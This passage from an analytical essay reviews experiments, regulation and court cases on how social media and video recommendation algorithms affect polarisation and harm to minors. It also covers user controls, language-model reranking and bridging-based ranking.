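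In June, a judge refused to overturn the award, which was $6 million according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but many similar claims are before state and federal courts in California, and the total would no longer be trivial if the same reasoning were applied across many of them.

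Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to minors, and the European Commission can act without proving that a product injured a particular child. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, partly over whether their designs encourage addictive use and draw young people into "rabbit holes". In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok can contest the finding or offer changes before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A July report by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, describes the law's risk-management rules as a key safeguard for minors.

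Since July 2025, Britain's children's codes have required platforms to protect under-18s from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to deal with the risks their recommenders create. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue. A critic quoted by LBC, a British radio station, complained that six months after the rules took effect, Ofcom had not investigated any major social media platform over harm to children. Ofcom has since said that YouTube and TikTok are still not doing enough. A July 2026 report published by the London School of Economics found that regulation was having an impact but called for independent audits of platforms' safety measures.

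In June 2026 the British government announced plans to ban under-16s from the main platforms, probably from spring 2027. The ban would not cover 16- and 17-year-olds or adults in distress, so recommenders would still select what they see.

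## Whether algorithmic feeds change political attitudes

An audit can record that YouTube recommended fifty gun-rights videos to someone, but not whether the videos changed that person's mind. Surveying viewers about their attitudes doesn't establish this either, because people who watch many gun-rights videos may have opposed gun control before they watched them.

Random assignment avoids this problem. When chance decides which feed each person gets, the groups start with roughly the same mix of opinions. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the feeds caused the difference. The result depends on the comparison feed, just as amplification depends on the baseline.

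### A copy of YouTube with adjustable recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In three of them, participants used a website that looked like YouTube. They watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. The videos and the links between them came from YouTube.

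Some participants got balanced recommendations, with two videos on each side of the issue. The others got slanted ones, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that disagreed. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again right after. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

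Slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among those people chose by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 for conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points. The first choice would match the slant of the starting video 75% of the time, the second 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, and the next two 56% and 53%. The average is 62%, against 50% with balanced recommendations. A 12-point shift over four choices is about half a video, so viewing differed little between people given slanted recommendations and those given balanced ones.

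Attitudes hardly changed, and most effects on policy opinions, trust in the media and affective polarisation (disliking the other party's supporters more than one's own) were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives' opinions 0.03 more conservative and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the data ruled out an effect larger than about 0.04, which is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step to the right on every five-point question.

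The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea more directly. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasing extremity had no detectable effect. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether the sequence was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade people a little, and the experiment could detect that effect.

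Participants in the first three experiments watched for only 23 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, effects on a small, susceptible group, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube. They defend the length by pointing out that persuasion experiments in the same journal had a median exposure of 101 seconds. That is a fair response to the claim that a single video can convert people, but it doesn't address the concern about slow change over years. The recommendations also weren't personalised, and for ethical reasons the team avoided subjects such as white nationalism, where the fear of radicalisation is greatest.

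### Switching Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran a much longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, described in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. They moved randomly chosen participants to a chronological feed for up to three months and left the rest on the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-affairs school where Guess works.

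People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce disagreement over issues and affective polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They found no significant change in either.

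In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticized the experiment, pointing out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking while it ran, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The group meant to have the usual algorithm therefore had a modified one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in this period.

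Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic one 59. If the emergency changes removed 24% of such posts from the algorithmic feed, it would have contained about 78 without the changes, and the gap would have been 22%. Nearly half of the reported difference might then be due to temporary measures. The calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their dates only partly overlap.

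The criticism mainly concerns what people saw. It means the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious algorithm, but it doesn't show that attitudes would have changed if Meta had not altered its ranking.

Meta could not block the findings of Guess and colleagues, and the academics had the final say over the text. In their original paper, they acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not learn from this general caveat that the ranking had changed partway through. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two researchers from the Meta project, the critics wrote that none of the project's original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. They also objected to academics' reliance on Meta's own classifiers. The critics seem right about the lack of explicit disclosure, even if the finding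 on attitudes holds.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Everyone in the Meta experiment who changed feeds went from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switches in both directions, without X's help. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users, 76% of whom had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished.

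The table compares those who switched with those who started on the same feed and stayed there. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Doesn't have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
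| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off was. The estimates are imprecise. The effect on opinions about the Trump investigations, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching off, because that comparison included about three times as many people. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation. The changes in opinion seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed much the same.

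Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27% against 22%) and far fewer from news outlets (11% against 27%). People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later went back to a chronological feed. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

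This matters for the Meta result because the participants had been using the algorithm before the experiment began. If it had already led them to follow certain pages, switching it off would have left those pages in their feeds. The algorithm could therefore have influenced their opinions earlier, even though switching it off had no effect over three months. This explanation also fits a 2018 experiment, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, in which people who left Facebook altogether became less polarised, since leaving the site removes the followed pages as well as the algorithm.

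The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the lasting effect is inferred from two different groups. The data on followed accounts covered only 556 of the people who had started with the chronological feed. Those people had chosen that feed themselves, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't measure.

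### Reranking hostile posts

Experiments that alter people's feeds usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare, as CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes. A browser extension can rearrange a feed without that cooperation, before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one on the feeds of 1,256 American users of X before the 2024 election, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the work in 2025.

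A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. It flagged posts that contained at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of the posts people saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either pushing flagged posts far down the feed or adding more of them. Each treatment group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

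| Change to the feed | Flagged posts seen | Warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts moved down | −91% | +2.1 |
| Flagged posts added | +23% | −2.5 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They took the final measurement a day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. The confidence intervals for both estimates only just exclude zero. Adding a few hostile posts also had about as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, which is odd and another reason not to trust the exact numbers.

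People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The changes to the feed had no measurable effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

This experiment shows that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because it compared the algorithm with altered versions of itself. Switching to a chronological feed probably changes the number of hostile posts by much less than 91%, which may be why Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation.

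*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a later six-month experiment, used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans around the 2024 election. It tested five alternative rankings, which promoted material such as reputable news and posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, these reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. At that effect size, a random person with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time. The experiment found no effect on empathy for opponents, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

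### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform | Length | Change | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Slanted instead of balanced recommendations | Little or none |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | Up to 3 months | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | On: some opinions more conservative. Off: none detected |
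| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1 week | Hostile posts removed or added | Feelings about the other party changed |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit | 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Slightly less affective polarisation |

The results differ more because of whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Guess and colleagues only switched it off, and when Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they found no effect on attitudes either. The length of the experiments can't be the main reason, since a week was enough to change attitudes on X and three months made no difference on Facebook.

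Findings also depend on which attitudes a study measures. Affective polarisation changed only when researchers ranked posts by their content, while opinions about current events changed when X's algorithm was on, perhaps because people hold those opinions less firmly than their party loyalty. Measures of polarisation can also miss a shift in one direction. If Democrats and Republicans both became 5 points more conservative, the distance between them would stay the same.

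Some of the difference probably comes from the platforms. Politics is a large part of X, and in 2023 its algorithm favoured conservative posts. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not change average opinion. A smaller study could also miss a small effect. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 in policy opinions, scored from 0 to 1. The standard deviation of such a score can't exceed 0.5, so even a change of 0.02 is at least 0.04 standard deviations, which is more than the effect Stray and colleagues found on affective polarisation.

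All five experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so the people who write posts had no reason to write differently. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that studies of individual users therefore miss the effect of ranking on what gets posted. If Facebook's algorithm encourages people to write angry posts, users with a chronological feed will read those posts too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. Milli and colleagues make the same objection to the Meta experiment. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would have a larger effect if a whole platform adopted them, but nobody has tested this.

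### From text feeds to video

None of these experiments switched a real video recommender on or off. The closest, cited by Liu and colleagues, is a study in which Yu, Haroon and others nudged the recommendations of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. People watched more news, from a more balanced range of sources, but their attitudes didn't detectably change. This result and the one from the copy of YouTube give reason to doubt that modest changes to video recommendations have large, quick effects on opinion, but they are weaker evidence about slow effects. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw roughly 1,100 posts in the week when their feeds changed, while most of Liu and colleagues' participants chose at most four videos.

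The effect of following accounts could well carry over to YouTube. Subscribers did most of the viewing of extremist channels in the browsing data described earlier, so one recommendation that leads to a subscription might matter for years. Following probably matters less on TikTok, where people spend most of their time in a feed that doesn't depend on it. The conservative shift is the result least likely to carry over, because it reflects what X's algorithm promoted in 2023.

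Repeating the X experiment on YouTube would be difficult. Researchers could pay people to watch only new videos from channels they subscribe to, but that would test only the effect of switching the recommender off. To test the effect of switching it on, they would need people who use YouTube without its recommendations, and probably very few people do, apart from new users, many of whom are children.

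## Other ways to change what gets recommended

Classifiers suppress certain kinds of video without changing how the rest are ranked. Exploration changes how the ranker learns, and survey-based targets change what it maximises. Viewers can also correct their own feeds, and platforms can reorder recommendations by standards other than predicted engagement. Governments can require some of these measures.

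### Buttons for unwanted videos

YouTube lets viewers click "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" on a recommendation, dislike a video, or delete it from their watch history. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested these options with 140 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic: the Alt-Right, criticism of religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. This raised the topic's share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then spent 40 steps trying to get rid of the topic using one method.

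The researchers also surveyed American adults about the buttons. The last column shows ratings from people who had used the button to remove unwanted recommendations.

| What the account did | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage | Users who knew the button existed | Users' rating of its effectiveness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Deleted watched videos from its history | −77% | 51% | 3.8 |
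| Clicked "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Disliked videos it had watched | −45% | 94% | 2.5 |
| Watched neutral news | −38% | – | – |
| Only refreshed the homepage | +32% | – | – |

The button that nearly everyone knew was one of the less effective ones. Users rated "Don't recommend channel" highest, perhaps because its effect is easy to see. Blocked channels almost never came back, but YouTube kept recommending other channels on the same topic. "Not interested" also reduced recommendations from those other channels. Each average comes from about 20 accounts, and the 32% rise among accounts where no button was used was not statistically significant, so small differences between the buttons mean little.

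No button significantly changed the recommendations next to a playing video. But the researchers always measured those recommendations while a video on the unwanted topic was open. The sidebar depends partly on which video is playing, so the result is weak evidence about what would appear next to an unrelated video.

The accounts were also more persistent than most people. In an earlier Mozilla study that Liu, Wu and Resnick cite, real viewers generally found the controls ineffective and said it took sustained effort to get results. A viewer also has to see an unwanted video and recognise it as unwanted before rejecting it. The 18-year-old who thought her anorexia wasn't a problem had no reason to click "Not interested".

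### Controls in words

Newer tools let people say what they want to see. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one by Kolluri and colleagues that uses language models to score posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Users then reorder their feeds by the values they choose. Other research systems, including CTRL-Rec and Bonsai, accept requests in ordinary language.

Someone recovering from an eating disorder could ask such a system not to recommend videos about weight before it had shown them any, which no button allows. The system would still have to recognise those videos, so it would make the same kinds of mistake as a classifier. It would also help only people who found it and made the effort to use it, and 44% of YouTube users in the survey hadn't heard of "Not interested".

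### Reranking with a language model

A platform could write the instructions itself. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried this on 9,848 viewing sessions from 97 Americans. Each session contained ten videos a person had watched in a row and the 30 sidebar recommendations an automated account got after copying that person's viewing. Three language models reordered the 30 recommendations using short summaries of the video transcripts.

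One prompt contained only an instruction to order the videos to suit the person's recent viewing. The other added instructions to broaden the range of topics and political views and to move conspiratorial or extreme videos down. The table covers only people whose viewing leaned right, because there were few left-leaning sessions. It gives the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither, which would be 50% in a random order.

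| Order | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Personalisation only | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Personalisation with added instructions | 43% | 24% | 29% |

A simpler method, which ranked videos by how closely their text resembled what the person had watched, scored 68%. So the problem seems to come from matching people's histories closely, with or without an instruction-following language model. GPT-5.6 Sol may have avoided the problem because of its built-in safeguards. In a separate test, it refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan videos. A platform that relied on those safeguards would depend on another company's decisions.

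The added instructions made the models worse than they were with personalisation only at putting videos similar to the person's next choice near the top. The models still did at least as well on this measure as YouTube, but YouTube's order scored no better than chance, so YouTube was probably ranking for something else. Nobody watched anything from the reordered lists, so we can't tell how the instructions would affect watch time or satisfaction.

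Another weak point is the use of GPT-4o-mini to label videos as conspiratorial or extreme. In a check against human labels for 300 videos, it found 88% of the problematic ones, but only 62% of the videos it flagged were problematic. The two human annotators agreed only moderately before discussing their differences (a kappa of 0.44). The rerankers may also share the labelling model's errors. If language models tend to misclassify angry talk shows as extremist, a reranker that moves angry talk shows down will look more successful than it is.

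### Ranking by approval across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people approve of across groups that usually disagree. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give a simple formula:

score(s) = the minimum of a(s, G) over all groups G

Here s is an item, such as a video, and a(s, G) is the share of group G that approves of it. An item's score is therefore its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 80 liberals and 20 conservatives rate three videos.

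| Video | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Approval overall | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks conservatives | 90% | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| Mocks liberals | 5% | 90% | 22% | 5% |
| Explains how a bill becomes law | 70% | 65% | 69% | 65% |

Ranking by overall approval puts the video that mocks conservatives first, partly because there are more liberals, while ranking by the bridging score puts the explainer first regardless of each group's size.

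Someone has to choose the groups before using this formula, and if there are many, any one of them can sink an item. X's Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, learns the main division from people's votes instead. It uses a form of matrix factorisation:

predicted vote = μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here μ is how readily people approve of things in general, iₚ is how much more readily person p does, and iₛ is how widely people approve of item s. The last term is the person's position on a scale such as left to right, multiplied by the item's position on the same scale.

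We can apply this to the example by placing liberals at −1 and conservatives at +1, setting μ and iₚ to zero, and treating approval rates as votes. The video that mocks conservatives then has an iₛ of 0.5 and a position of −0.4, so the sum is 0.9 for liberals and 0.1 for conservatives. The explainer has an iₛ of 0.675 and a position close to zero. An ordinary recommender would use the whole sum and show liberals the mocking video. Community Notes relies on iₛ, so it favours the explainer.

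*Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the number of scales determines which disagreements the system can detect. With only a left–right scale, a note could pass even if religious and secular people were sharply divided over it.

Approval across groups is also a poor test of truth. *Community Notes* (2025) cites the criticism that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false. If 95% of one group and 20% of another approved of an accurate vaccine video, it would score 20%, far below the explainer.

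### Field results for bridging

In 2024 Konya and colleagues used both methods with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A language model condensed the highest-scoring statements into joint ones, and at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with every statement in the final set. The participants already worked for peace, and the study had no comparison group. The result shows that bridging can help find agreement in a difficult setting, but it doesn't show that a feed can create agreement.

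The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, tested bridging on ordinary users. One of its five rankings was close to the formula and replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. On its own, this ranking had no statistically significant effect on affective polarisation, and neither did promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity.

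When the ranking also moved insults and outrage down, polarisation fell by 0.042 standard deviations. Adding posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics reduced it by 0.044. All five estimates were reductions, so the experiment doesn't show that adding news works and bridging doesn't. Part of the overall fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some wouldn't consider an improvement.

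Stray and colleagues also measured how the rankings affected engagement. Across the five rankings, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Someone who used all three would have spent about 15 seconds a day less on them. The team's blog post about the results is titled *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which fits the result on X better than those on Facebook and Reddit. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and with posts chosen to challenge stereotypes about the parties.

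These costs and the benefits are both small. The browser extension couldn't alter phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform making the same changes might see larger costs and benefits.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). These are the main ones that concern recommenders:

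| Article | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions |
| 34 and 35 | Assess the risks its recommender creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them |
| 38 | Offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling |
| 40 | Give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks |

*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that an option without profiling is, roughly, a recommender that isn't personalised. Dev might get something like the popularity list, which gave the jazz concert a low estimate. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, people with a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so many users may have good reasons not to choose an option without profiling.

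Others may not find the option to leave the profiled feed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined how auditors had checked these controls. Meta's auditors inspected Facebook but did not examine how people experienced the controls. They concluded that the choice of recommender was "directly and easily accessible", and said almost exactly the same about Instagram. In October 2025, however, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to stop its apps from switching people back to the profiled feed.

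The European Commission has also had to enforce access to data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The Commission took longer to challenge a ranking system directly. Its February 2026 finding against TikTok concerned addictive design as a whole, though the changes it suggested included adapting the recommender, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In July 2026 it made a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook, which also covered personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). On 6 November, it announced that the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's "For You" feed also appeared to break the law (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

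Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned with the effect of repetition. They concluded that TikTok's own remedies failed, because refreshing the feed helped only briefly and "not interested" stopped working after a while. This doesn't contradict the YouTube study, which tested a different platform and stopped measuring after 40 steps. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't check the result.

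The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. This would help someone who lingers on sad videos but wants to stop seeing them. It would do less for someone who asks for dieting videos while ill, and the recommender would have little information about a user who never states a preference.

A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. YouTube already uses survey-based predictions as well, so a ban worded that way might not require it to change much.

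TikTok can still contest the findings, and the Commission has not yet made a final decision. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) argues that the case matters for other large platforms with similar feeds, since they have the same duties. *Agentic AI* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the rules will lead to changes beyond initial compliance. The Amsterdam order suggests that they can, at least when someone goes to court over a specific control.

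### Recommendations in US courts

American law has no equivalent set of duties, and US courts disagree about whether a recommendation is the platform's own speech. Section 230 protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of what its users post, and the First Amendment protects the platform's own speech from government control. A platform would like both protections, but if a recommendation is its own speech, Section 230 may not cover it.

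In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about YouTube recommending Islamic State videos, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 protects platforms from liability for their recommendations. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave.

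A federal appeals court soon applied that reasoning against a platform. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a choking "challenge" to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't block her mother's claim. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a man murdered in the Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer, but the court treated ranking as part of publishing other people's posts, which Section 230 protects.

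Judge Davila's view that personalised feeds only reflect users' interests weakens platforms' First Amendment defence. That makes it easier for states to regulate such feeds, but doesn't by itself make platforms liable for what the feeds recommend.

### Who should choose the values

Someone has to decide what a ranking favours, and at present this is mostly the platform's staff. YouTube's staff write the reward that determines how much each click counts in training, and the company doesn't publish it. Written instructions to a language model would be easier for outsiders to read, but only if the platform released them. They would also still reflect somebody's opinion, since Ghasemian and colleagues describe prompt design as "a value-laden choice rather than a neutral default", and their own prompt assumes that people should see a wider range of political views.

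The case for letting users decide is strongest when they are the only ones affected. If Dev wants jazz every night, nobody else has much reason to object. The case is weaker for videos that harm people other than the viewer.

*Community by Design* (2025) proposes ranking content by its value to the groups a person belongs to, with more weight on the groups that person is most devoted to. This might suit members of a gardening club, but it could be bad for a teenager who is having doubts about a strict religious upbringing, because they would keep seeing what the congregation approves of.

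Governments have a good claim to set rules for children and to require platforms to disclose how their systems work. Their claim to decide which political posts are good for people is weaker, because a government could call its critics divisive and have their posts demoted.

Bridging doesn't remove this difficulty. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it. But a ranking that rewards approval from both sides lets either side keep a video's score down by disapproving of it. In the American South of 1960, a film calling for an end to segregation would have scored very low.
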